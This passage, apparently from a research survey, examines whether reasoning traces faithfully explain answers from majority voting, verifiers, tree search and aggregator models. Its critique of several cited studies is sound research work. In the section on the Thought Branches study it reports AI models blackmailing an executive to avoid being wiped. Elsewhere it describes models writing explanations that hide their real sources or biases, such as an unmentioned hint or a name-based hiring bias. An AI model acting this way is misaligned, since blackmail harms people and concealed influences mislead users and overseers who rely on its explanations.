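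The number of discarded branches also matters to the reader when the argument has not been checked, because each extra candidate is another chance for a fallible verifier to score a bad one too highly. The same is true of best-of-n sampling.

### Forcing the answer to depend on the path

A path can fail even as a justification if the model got its answer from somewhere else. Two DeepMind papers proposed designs to prevent this. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) split each reasoning step into two operations. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) then added a way to decide when to stop and a search over paths.

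The system receives a question and a list of statements. A selection model picks some of the statements by their labels, such as "sent 3", so it can't invent facts. An inference model then writes a conclusion from the selected statements alone, without the question. The system adds this conclusion to the list and repeats the process. After each step, a third model checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the third model picks the option that best matches that conclusion, this time without the question.

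In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system selects the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. It then adds that more pathways usually mean less congestion. It finally concludes that more runways usually reduce congestion and picks the option of building more runways.

Creswell and Shanahan call a trace connected if every statement it uses comes from the original list or an earlier conclusion, and valid if each conclusion also follows logically. Their design ensures that almost all traces are connected. On a set of science questions, the system made up facts in about 1% of cases, compared with 10% for a model trained to write a proof and then an answer. That model's rate rose to 60% when the list included irrelevant statements. The design encourages valid steps but can't guarantee them,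 because a language model still writes each conclusion.

To test whether the answers depended on the statements, the researchers replaced them with statements from another problem. The new system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The proof-and-answer model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 30.0%, which suggests that it could often answer without the relevant facts. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the new system could reply "unknown", which counts as a wrong answer, while guessing among four options would score 25%.

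The design makes the answer depend on the path, but it doesn't explain why the system took that path. Both the selection model and the verifier that guides a beam search over possible paths receive the question as input. Suppose the airport question included a remark that a professor favors more runways. The selection model could use the remark to choose statements about runways. The resulting path would be connected and might be valid, but it would not mention the professor's view.

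On the science questions with irrelevant statements in the list, the search raised accuracy from 55.9% to 72.9%, so it turned a wrong answer or an "unknown" into a right one on at least 17% of them. The researchers had trained the verifier to prefer steps that were both logically valid and on the shortest known proof. That preference helps explain why the system returned the path it did, but it does not appear in the path.

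### Explaining a choice by what the search rejected

One way to explain a search is to compare the chosen move with one the user had in mind and asks "why not" about. Researchers in planning and games have built systems that answer these questions from a record of the search tree.

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that answers questions about a tree search used to assign public transit passengers to vehicles. A dispatcher can ask why the system chose a vehicle, why it didn't choose another, or what would happen on an alternative route. The program turns the question into a logical condition, for example that a vehicle stays within its capacity in every future state. It then checks the condition throughout the search tree and puts the result into a prepared sentence.

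In one example, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 PM. The program reports that the search simulated about 150 possible futures and that the chosen vehicle was late in about 10% of them. The expected delay ranged from 19 to 27 minutes. The recommended route alone would not have shown the dispatcher this risk.

An and colleagues surveyed 82 people, who rated these explanations significantly higher than those of two other methods for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability. The ratings are encouraging, but they measure how well people felt they understood the decision. An explanation can be satisfying and true without giving the reason the search made its choice. For example, if a dispatcher asks about a rejected vehicle, the program may correctly report that the vehicle would arrive late, even though the search rejected it for a low total reward that also depended on other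 passengers.

For board games, *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) presents a method that generates "why" and "why not" arguments by comparing a move's statistics with those of its alternatives. The method is a proof of concept for Ludii, a system that can play many games.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) replaced the prepared sentences with a language model that reads the statistics and writes the explanation. They tested it on a small game in which a player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. Of 21 explanations, 15 contained all the key evidence the researchers looked for. They did not run a user study.

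Their sample explanation shows how such a summary can go wrong. The search moved left because that move had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. The language model's explanation gave this reason correctly, but added that moving down was rejected because of a 34.1% risk. Later it put the risk of moving down at 78.4% and of moving left at 58.4%. If the 34.1% figure were right, moving down would have been safer than moving left. The explanation also omitted at least one available move.

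Both the transit program and the language-model explainer can run extra simulations when a user asks about a branch that the search barely explored. These simulations help show whether the rejected move was good, but they can't show why the search rejected it, because they ran after the search made its choice. Suppose a user asks why the system did not choose Y in the earlier example, and 50 new trials give Y an average of 0.70. Y was probably the better step, but the search chose X because Y's first four trials had averaged only 0.48.

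## When a model reads all the traces and writes the answer

A vote, a verifier or a tree search can return only an answer that some line of reasoning reached. An aggregator model reads several traces and then writes its own text, so it can also return an answer that none of them contains. Unlike an ordinary trace, this text is written after the model has read the competing answers, so it could explain why the system returned one rather than another. But the text is also a sampled trace, and the aggregator may have reached its answer in a way the text doesn't describe.

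### Asking a model for the most consistent response

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extended voting to tasks where a program can't check whether two answers match. The system samples several responses, usually eight, puts them all in one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. In one example, each response was a list, and no two lists were the same. The model picked the list whose entries appeared most often across all the responses.

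On math problems, where an ordinary vote also works, having the model pick a response did almost as well as voting. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K when it picked the response and 90.4% with a vote. The two methods agreed more often than they were correct. With 16 responses instead of eight, they agreed less often, and the model's picks were less accurate on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues suggest that long prompts and the model's "imperfect counting ability" may be the cause.

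The vote count explains the result of a majority vote, but a model that reads all the responses at best estimates that count, and other features of the prompt can affect its choice. When answers tied for the most votes, the voting program chose the first response that gave one of them, while the model sometimes chose a different response because of its format. Asking the model for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one also changed its choices, raising two quality scores by about two points on summaries of long documents. Shuffling the responses five times hardly changed average accuracy, but the model may still have changed its answers to individual questions.

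A developer can also ask the model to write a new answer. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) merges segments on which several responses agree. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) uses two nearly identical prompts, one for the number of the correct response and one for a correct answer with reasoning. If the model returns a number, the reader can look up the chosen trace, as in best-of-n sampling, but there may be no such trace if the model writes a new answer.

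### Multi-Chain Reasoning

In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) objected early on that voting leaves "no single reasoning chain that can be considered as an explanation". They added that voting discards useful facts in the losing traces and may produce no clear winner when many answers are possible.

In one of their examples, the question is whether the film director Brad Peyton needed to know about seismology. A vote over three traces returned "no". One of the traces that ended in "no" included the fact that seismology is the study of earthquakes, which the other two lacked. A model that read all three traces combined this fact with others about Peyton and the film *San Andreas*, and correctly answered "yes".

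Their method, Multi-Chain Reasoning, has three steps:

1. A language model breaks the question into intermediate questions and answers each one using evidence from a search engine.
2. The system repeats this to get five traces, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling at a temperature of 0.7.
3. A language model with a different prompt, the meta-reasoner, receives the intermediate questions and answers from all five traces. It writes a step-by-step explanation and then the final answer.

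With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the method beat a vote over five traces on all seven question sets. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, to 5.7 points on HotpotQA.

Yoran and colleagues also tested the meta-reasoner with only the greedy trace. On HotpotQA, this version scored 56.4, compared with 51.3 for the vote and 57.0 for the full method, so most of the gain came from having a model read one trace and answer again. The extra traces mattered more on StrategyQA, where the single-trace version scored 70.0, below the vote's 72.2, and the full method scored 73.6.

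Yoran and colleagues then estimated how often an explanation combined traces. They used a program to find explanations in which one sentence closely matched only one trace and another sentence matched a different trace but not the first. These made up 20% of StrategyQA explanations and 25% of Fermi explanations. The researchers read 50 of them from each set and judged that a tenth were better than any single trace, while the rest paraphrased reasoning that one trace already contained. By this estimate, combining traces produced a better explanation on about 2% of the questions in the two sets.

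### What the 90% match measures

Four of the researchers scored 600 of the meta-reasoner's explanations by hand, 100 from each of six question sets. They rated 82% as highly relevant to answering the question and fewer than 3% as irrelevant. For the highly relevant ones, they then answered the question themselves using only the explanation. Their answer matched the model's in 90% of cases, or 95% without the Fermi problems.

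This test measures whether a reader can predict the answer from the explanation. Yoran and colleagues call it a test of faithfulness and cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who instead define faithfulness by the process that produced the answer. Suppose an aggregator given the library problem counts the final answers, chooses 72 and then writes a correct derivation of 72. Every careful reader of the derivation would also answer 72, so the readers' answers would match the aggregator's perfectly, even though the aggregator didn't use the derivation to choose 72.

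A mismatch doesn't prove an explanation is unfaithful either. When Lanham and colleagues altered a step in the television problem, the model switched its answer to 4.67%, although a reader of its text would probably have chosen 7.2%.

The match is still useful because an explanation that leads readers to a different answer fails to justify the model's answer, whatever caused that answer. Yoran and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers from each question set. A correct explanation preceded 40% of the errors on QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about cause and effect, and 17% on StrategyQA. In these cases the stated reasoning did not determine the answer, even though the model wrote the answer immediately after it.

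### Training a model to aggregate

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used reinforcement learning to train an aggregator called AggLM. Its prompt contains a math problem, eight attempted solutions and a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct. It also includes instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. During training, the model gets a reward only if its final answer is right.

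On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.7% of the problems in a single attempt and 45.9% with a majority vote over eight attempts. AggLM, which has the same number of parameters, reached 50.0% from the same sets of eight attempts. Without the extra training, it reached 44.9%, slightly below the vote. AggLM gained most over voting when the most common answer had few votes, and the two methods did about equally well when that answer had many.

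AggLM's reward depends only on the answer, so its training doesn't encourage it to report which solutions it used. Zhao and colleagues print two examples that include both the model's private thinking and the solution it wrote for the user. In both, the model compares the supplied solutions with one another or with its own work while thinking, but never mentions them in the solution for the user.

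In the first example, a geometry problem, all the supplied solutions were wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. In its thinking, AggLM calculated 510, considered switching to 508, wrote that it was not sure and finally kept 510, which is correct. The version for the user derives 510 without mentioning the conflict or the doubt. Zhao and colleagues describe the answer as a synthesis of useful strategies from the supplied solutions. The printed excerpt is also consistent with a model that solved the problem afresh and then examined why the other answers differed.

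The second problem is to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which always taking the largest coin that fits uses the fewest possible coins. The coins are worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. One supplied solution had the right answer, 610. AggLM compared it with a solution that gave 950 and adopted the first solution's count of 390 amounts for which the rule fails. The version for the user presents this count without naming its source and gives a wrong reason for it, that the amount left after the 25-cent coins can be made with fewer coins. For 32 cents, the rule takes a 25-cent coin and leaves 7 cents, which can only be made with seven 1-cent coins. Giving up the 25-cent coin reduces the total from eight coins to five, three 10-cent and two 1-cent coins.

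Rewarding only the answer can also make the explanation disappear. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, trained aggregators with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters in a similar way. The aggregators' written reasoning shrank until it often only repeated placeholder words from the instructions. A version trained to write no reasoning was only slightly less accurate. About 95% of the largest aggregator's correct answers on MATH were copied from one of the five supplied solutions. In most of the apparent exceptions, the grading program had failed to extract a supplied answer.

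Qi and colleagues also trained some aggregators on written examples of reasoning, and these models gave more readable explanations. But GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the examples after receiving the correct answers, so the aggregators learned to imitate explanations written with the answer already known. The readability of their explanations is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness.

### Long agent runs and their summaries

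An agent that researches a question may take dozens of steps, each with reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result. Several such runs can be too long for one prompt. A model can summarize each run first, so that the aggregator receives only the summaries.

Summaries can leave out what a reader needs to explain the answer. If the summaries in the building-contract example gave only verdicts, the aggregator would receive "not liable" six times, with no sign that the grounds conflict. It might then produce a confident argument based on a ground rejected in most of the traces.

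*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measured how summaries affect answer quality. On a set of difficult medical questions that call for long responses, a single run by GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7. An aggregator that read summaries of eight runs scored 7.4, while one that read only the eight final responses scored 15.7. Summaries did slightly better than final answers alone on BrowseComp, a set of factual questions that require long web searches, probably because the summaries keep some of the evidence behind each answer.

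Lee and colleagues' own system, AggAgent, gives the aggregator tools to fetch the final responses, search a run for keywords and read selected steps in full. It scored 28.0 on the medical questions and had the highest average score across six question sets with each of the three models tested. It added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 41% for summaries. Hiding the agents' private reasoning from the aggregator lowered its average score by 2.8 points with the smallest model, but by only 0.03 points with the largest. The agents' tool results therefore seem to have mattered more than their written reasoning.

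The tool log shows which passages AggAgent opened, which an ordinary aggregator's text does not. A passage that AggAgent never opened can have influenced it only indirectly, through that run's final response. The log doesn't show which of the opened passages mattered, and the reason AggAgent submits with its answer is ordinary model text that may be unfaithful.

An aggregator with the full record can still miss the mistakes in it. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the complete logs of several agent teams. GPT-4o beat a majority vote in many cases, but the researchers note that it can struggle to identify errors buried in the logs.

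### Reading internal states instead of text

Some aggregators read numbers stored during each run instead of the text of the traces. As a language model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when it writes later tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, trained a model to read the keys and values from several parallel runs directly. Their system, Parallel-Synthesis, started writing 2.5 to 11 times sooner than an aggregator that read text, and matched or beat it on seven of nine question sets.

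Results on small sets varied widely. Parallel-Synthesis solved 14 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME and the text-based aggregator solved 7, but each solved 19 of the 2024 problems.

This design makes the answer harder to explain. The stored numbers for a run's output also depend on the instructions and steps that came before it, so they may contain information that the output's text does not. Someone who read all the outputs might still not know everything the aggregator had received.

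The researchers argue that their system reasons over the runs instead of just counting answers, because it beat a vote on nearly every set where they ran one. That result suggests it did more than count. But a model that ignored the runs and solved the problem again could also beat a vote over three attempts, especially since the researchers scored every tied vote as wrong.

### Counting, reading or solving again

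Suppose an aggregator reads the 20 traces on the library problem, answers 72 and explains that the traces ending in 62 subtracted the novels twice. It may have found that mistake by reading the traces, but it may also have copied the most common answer and written a justification afterwards, or solved this easy problem itself and made little use of the traces.

The wording sometimes suggests which of these happened. Sun and colleagues sorted models' written evaluations of solutions by whether the model solved the problem independently or followed the solution's steps. In one case, GPT-5.4 rederived every value in a solution with scrambled steps, confirmed the final answer of 19 hours and called the order merely "not ideal". However, human labels matched a model's labels on only 73 of 100 evaluations. The sorting also assumes that the wording accurately reflects how the model evaluated the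 solution.

Changing the aggregator's input gives better evidence, much as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes changing a step to test a single trace. For the library problem, three changes would have these results:

| Change to the traces | If it counts answers | If it relies on the reasoning | If it solves afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the stated answers 72 and 62, but leave the steps | 62 | 72 | 72 |
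| Add ten copies of a trace that ends in 62 | 62 | 72 | 72 |
| Change 24 to 20 in the steps, but leave the stated answers | 72 | Probably 76, unless it catches the error | 72 |

Real aggregators may mix these processes, so a researcher would have to measure how often each change affects the answer.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) ran several tests of this kind on Qwen3-4B, using 60 problems from the 2025 AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The model read four solutions, each cut off at its first answer, and then answered. For comparison, the model also solved the problem again without seeing the four solutions.

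| Correct solutions among the four | Reads the solutions | Solves afresh | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, the aggregator scored 15.5%, but the model did better without the solutions. The 15.5% therefore does not prove that the aggregator combined correct steps from flawed solutions, even though it could not have copied a correct answer. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) makes the usual argument for reading traces, that a trace with a wrong answer may contain a correct partial derivation. In this experiment, any such benefit was smaller than the harm the wrong solutions did.

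The model could combine solutions when it had to. Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each available only in a different wrong solution. The model got 76.7% of these right when it read the full solutions, and none when it saw only their final answers or no solutions at all. These results don't show how often it combines solutions on ordinary problems.

Another comparison gave the model only the four final answers, without the solution text. When at least two answers were correct, this was almost as accurate as giving it the full solutions, with a difference of 0.8 points when graders used the last answer in each response. (The gap was 16.1 points when they used the first answer, but some responses stated an intermediate value before the correct final answer.) The model may therefore have relied mainly on the stated answers in these cases, or used them to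 check a new solution of its own.

Farmanfarmaian also tested the effect of a stated answer directly. In sets where all four solutions were wrong, he moved each final answer to a separate line and replaced it with another wrong value, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The model became 6.8 percentage points more likely to return the new value. Hiding the answers did not improve accuracy, perhaps because they sometimes still appeared in the reasoning.

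When the model was given solutions to entirely different problems, its accuracy fell 16.4 points below that of a fresh attempt, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of those solutions. An answer copied from a different problem has no sound justification, so any convincing derivation of it would have to be false.

These results come from one small model that wasn't trained to aggregate, and the loss from wrong solutions was barely statistically significant. A frontier model might behave quite differently.

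*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined cases where most traces were wrong but some were right. On GSM8K, a model that judged the traces chose the correct answer in only 6.7% of these cases, compared with 34.7% for a model that solved the problem again. The paper's method, which compares evidence where the traces diverge, reached 65.4%. The judge may have followed the majority, or it may have judged the mistaken reasoning to be correct. On harder competition problems, it chose correctly in 72.7% of such cases, so it did not always side with the majority.

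These experiments measured what changed the aggregator's answer but did not check whether its explanation reported the cause. Researchers could test both by treating a swapped answer like the hint in the biased-hint test and counting how often the explanation acknowledges it. Each version of the prompt would need many runs because the aggregator's text is also sampled. Explanations like AggLM's two printed solutions would score zero because they mention none of the supplied solutions.

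## Testing whether a trace is faithful to an aggregated answer

Applying a single-trace test, such as early answering, to every trace in a batch gives information about the traces but not necessarily about the answer the system returns.

### A study of faithfulness under voting

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) applied a single-trace test to majority voting. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.7, with 1, 5 and 20 traces per problem.

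The test was a simplified form of early answering. The model also answered each problem without reasoning, at temperature zero. A trace scored 1 if its final answer differed from the answer given without reasoning, which Mehta took as a sign that the reasoning had mattered, and 0 if the two matched. The faithfulness score is the average over traces.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 traces | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 traces |
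|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting on faithfulness depends on the model. The proposed explanation for Claude is "overthinking", meaning that its initial answers are accurate but writing several lines of reasoning makes it reconsider them.

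### Why the number of traces should not change the score

A model that writes one of 20 traces has no information about the other 19, so it can't reason differently because there are more of them. Let D be the direct answer to a problem and A_i the final answer of trace i. The expected average score over n traces is

(1/n) · Σ_i P(A_i ≠ D) = P(A ≠ D)

The expected average does not depend on the number of traces, because every trace has the same chance of differing from D. Drawing more traces only makes the average less noisy.

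In the library problem, if the model's direct answer is 72, the 11 traces that end in 72 all score 0 and the nine that end in 62 or 96 all score 1, for an average of 0.45. Only the nine traces that made a mistake and lost the vote count as faithful. The score also can't distinguish between the winning traces, since they all end in the same answer, so it doesn't help in deciding which of them to display.

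Something other than the number of traces must therefore have moved Claude's score from 0.270 to 0.891 and back to 0.661. The changes are too large to be due to chance, because a score of 0.270 from 100 problems has a margin of error of about 0.09. They would also be unexplained if Mehta had scored the voted answer instead of each trace. A vote over five traces can go against the direct answer only if at least three of them differ from it. If 27% of traces differ overall, or 1.35 out of five on average, that can happen on at most 45% of problems, which is below both 0.661 and 0.891.

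One possible cause is a technical fault. The scoring formula gives a 1 whenever the two answers don't match, so an empty or unreadable reply to the direct question would count as evidence of faithfulness. If the other replies behaved as they did with one trace, a failure rate of about 85% would produce the score for five traces, and about 54% would produce the score for 20. Failed requests are plausible because the experiment sent 100 requests at a time through an outside service that limits traffic, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation. A change in the model version behind the service could also be the cause.

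### Other problems with the figures

An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on 100 problems, since each answer is either right or wrong. It would fit a smaller set, such as 52 right answers out of 70. Mehta's own breakdown gives 74 right answers out of 100. Claude solved 78 problems with one trace. With 20 traces, it missed 18 of those but solved 14 others.

The confidence intervals for faithfulness are also too narrow. Each extends about 0.04 to either side of the score. With one trace per problem, each score is the average of 100 zeros and ones, so the interval should extend 0.09 to 0.10 to either side. Intervals as narrow as the published ones would require roughly 460 to 600 problems.

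The reported effect size for Claude is impossible too. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual scores. With one trace, the 27 ones and 73 zeros have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Even if the scores for five traces had no spread, d could not exceed about 2, but Mehta reports 2.73. For 20 traces, the maximum is about 1.2, but the reported value is 1.82.

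GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored surprisingly low on GSM8K, at 78%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes GSM8K as an older benchmark that researchers consider "saturated", meaning that they attribute most remaining errors to faulty labels. Even PaLM-540B came close to 78% with a majority vote in 2022. Mehta's program may have misread some answers. When its other patterns failed, it took the last number in the response, so it could read a trace ending "72 of the 96 books are left" as 96. Such a misreading lowers measured accuracy and, if the direct answer is 72, also raises the faithfulness score.

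The results for the other three models are more believable because their scores stayed roughly level, as expected from the argument. The largest change was DeepSeek's rise of 0.101, which is about the margin of error for a single set of 100 scores. GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy with five traces is also plausible, but the evidence is weak. Its p-value of 0.031 is the lowest of eight comparisons, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one value below 0.05 by chance about a third of the time.

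Mehta's division into easy and hard problems also needs a control. A problem counted as hard if one random trace got it wrong, and GPT-5.2 then solved 82% of the hard problems with 20 traces. Many of these may have been ordinary problems that the first trace missed by chance and a second single trace would have solved.

Early answering can test the whole system if we compare a vote over 20 traces with a vote over 20 answers given without reasoning. If both votes return 72, the system did not need the written reasoning to reach 72. Because the test compares the answers the votes return, its result can change with the number of traces.

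### Studying the distribution of traces

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying a single trace is inadequate because a reasoning model has a distribution of possible traces for each prompt. One sample shows that a sentence came before an outcome, but not whether the outcome would have been less likely without it.

They measure a sentence's effect by resampling:

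1. Keep the trace up to the point just before the sentence.
2. Let the model write the rest again, 100 times.
3. Select the continuations that replace the sentence with one of a different meaning, and compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the sentence is present.

The size of the difference between the two sets of outcomes is the sentence's importance. Macar and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

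A model often returns to an idea after researchers remove it. If they delete "My primary goal is survival" from one line, a similar sentence may appear two lines later, and the comparison will then understate the deleted sentence's effect. The researchers therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer reappears. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. A second measure of importance uses only continuations in which no similar sentence appears.

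### Stated reasons that had little effect

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 pm. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him, and their traces often mention survival as a reason. The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

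Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking roughly one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were just two possible outcomes and importance was calculated with natural logarithms, that would be like moving the chance of blackmail from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had a larger effect.

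A reader of one of these traces would probably conclude that the model blackmailed the executive to survive. The resampling suggests that stating this reason in the trace contributed little to the decision. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part. Their method tests only the text, and the model could represent that goal internally without stating it.

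The source of a replacement sentence also mattered. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail. Resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with a similar meaning had much larger effects, and for some targets blackmail stopped entirely. In the blackmail traces, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Editing a trace by hand can therefore underestimate how much the model relies on it.

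### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

A second experiment examined influences that the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint from a professor toward a wrong option. The model answered each version 100 times. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

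They then cut each trace at every sentence, as in early answering, put each fragment in a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. If the hint had acted through one badly flawed step, the share of hinted answers would have jumped at that step. If it had acted outside the text, the fragments would have made little difference.

The share usually rose gradually as the fragments grew longer. The hint seems to have slightly changed many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as real but biased reasoning, not a made-up justification.

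Part of the rise would appear in any trace that ends in a given answer, because its later sentences commit to that answer. But because the rise is gradual, a reader can't find the hint's influence by looking for one false sentence. Every step may look reasonable, and the model without the hint often continued from it.

A third experiment found a similar pattern across many traces. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates based on resumes that differed only in the name, which was typical of either a Black woman or a White man. The researchers used 500 traces for each version of each resume. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to be more common in the traces for the Black woman's name, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a statistical model, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions. Traces almost never state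 this kind of bias, and no single trace can show a difference in how often a sentence appears.

### How a vote can amplify a small influence

When an influence shifts many traces slightly, a vote over those traces can shift much more. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a hint that no trace mentions raises the chance of the hinted answer from 45% to 55% per trace. This is a constructed calculation, not an experimental result, though the 10-point shift matches the minimum effect in the transplant experiment. If the traces are independent and each has probability p of ending in the hinted answer, a vote over 101 traces returns that answer with probability

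Σ_{k=51}^{101} C(101, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(101−k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of 101.

| Traces in the vote | Hinted answer wins without the hint | Hinted answer wins with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With 101 traces, the hint raises the chance of the hinted answer by 68 points, compared with 10 points for a single trace. Yet out of 100 traces, about 55 end in the hinted answer with the hint and about 45 without it, so the hint accounts for only about 10 of the 55, or 18%. If the displayed trace is picked at random from those that gave the winning answer, it will usually be one the model could easily have written without the hint. That trace may be faithful about its own answer, even though the hint often decided the vote.

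Voting amplifies an influence only if the influence pushes an answer past its rivals or close to them. If the hint raised the chance that a single trace gives the hinted answer from 20% to 30%, a vote over 101 traces would return that answer less than 0.01% of the time. The vote would remove the influence almost completely, while a user who got a single trace would see the hinted answer 10 percentage points more often.

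### Correlated errors and shared errors

The calculation assumes independent traces. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give an approximation for a vote between two answers when the traces are correlated. For a very large number of traces, an answer with average probability s wins with probability

Φ((s − 1/2) / √(ρ · s · (1 − s)))

Here ρ is the correlation between two traces and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.1, the hint would move the vote from about 38% to 62%, instead of from 16% to 84%. Correlated traces share some information, so at this correlation 101 traces carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

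The correlation between attempts depends on whether the problem stays the same or varies. For repeated attempts by one small model on the same problem, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of about 0.0007, using five sessions of 256 attempts each. That would leave the figures of 16% and 84% almost unchanged. Across different problems, they found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, because two attempts at the same problem tend to both succeed if it is easy and both fail if it is hard.

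With a correlation of 0.4, the same approximation gives a shift from 44% to 56%, barely more than for a single trace. Averaging a hint's effect over a whole benchmark would hide differences between questions, because the hint may reverse the vote on the few that are close to a tie and do nothing on the rest.

Votes from different models can also be correlated. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which the errors of nine models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine worth only about two independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise found that 28 language models often made errors on the same cases. Branches of a search tree that share an opening are also likely to be correlated.

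Independent traces can still make the same mistake because the model strongly favors one wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on, for both models and on all five question sets. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51%.

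A small influence can reverse a vote more easily when errors are concentrated on one wrong answer. Suppose 40% of traces give the right answer, and a hint moves 10 percentage points from it to a wrong answer. If that wrong answer started with 25%, it now wins by 35% to 30%. If errors were scattered and the same wrong answer started with only 5%, it still loses by 15% to 30%.

Reasoning also makes the model wrong less often, which has the opposite effect. Althoubi found that the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled in overall accuracy. A reasoning model may therefore have fewer questions on which a hint can reverse the vote, but on those questions the wrong traces are more likely to agree.

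### A test for the whole system

A researcher can test an explanation of the returned answer by changing an input, rerunning the whole procedure and checking whether the result matches what the explanation implies. Several groups already use this test, called counterfactual simulatability, on single responses.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that automates the method. It collects 30 responses to a prompt, and a language model looks for unexpected behavior in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behavior occurs. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short program and misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The program named its two inputs "max" and "min", although the code did not use them that way. After the agent renamed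 them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

Pres and colleagues change a factor described as decisive in the trace and check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. This can expose a false reason but not an influence the trace omits, so a thorough test must also change factors the trace doesn't mention.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adds a baseline in which a predictor guesses the model's answer to the changed question without the explanation. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation, and only the improvement counts in the explanation's favor. In the library problem, if the students borrow half of the books instead of a quarter, anyone who can do the arithmetic will predict 48 without seeing the displayed trace, so the trace gets no credit for that prediction. The predictor also has to guess the model's answer rather than the correct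 one. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the predictor's instructions include a warning that the model is often wrong.

These pieces can be combined into a test for a system that aggregates many traces. It is not an established procedure, but it needs only small changes to the existing ones:

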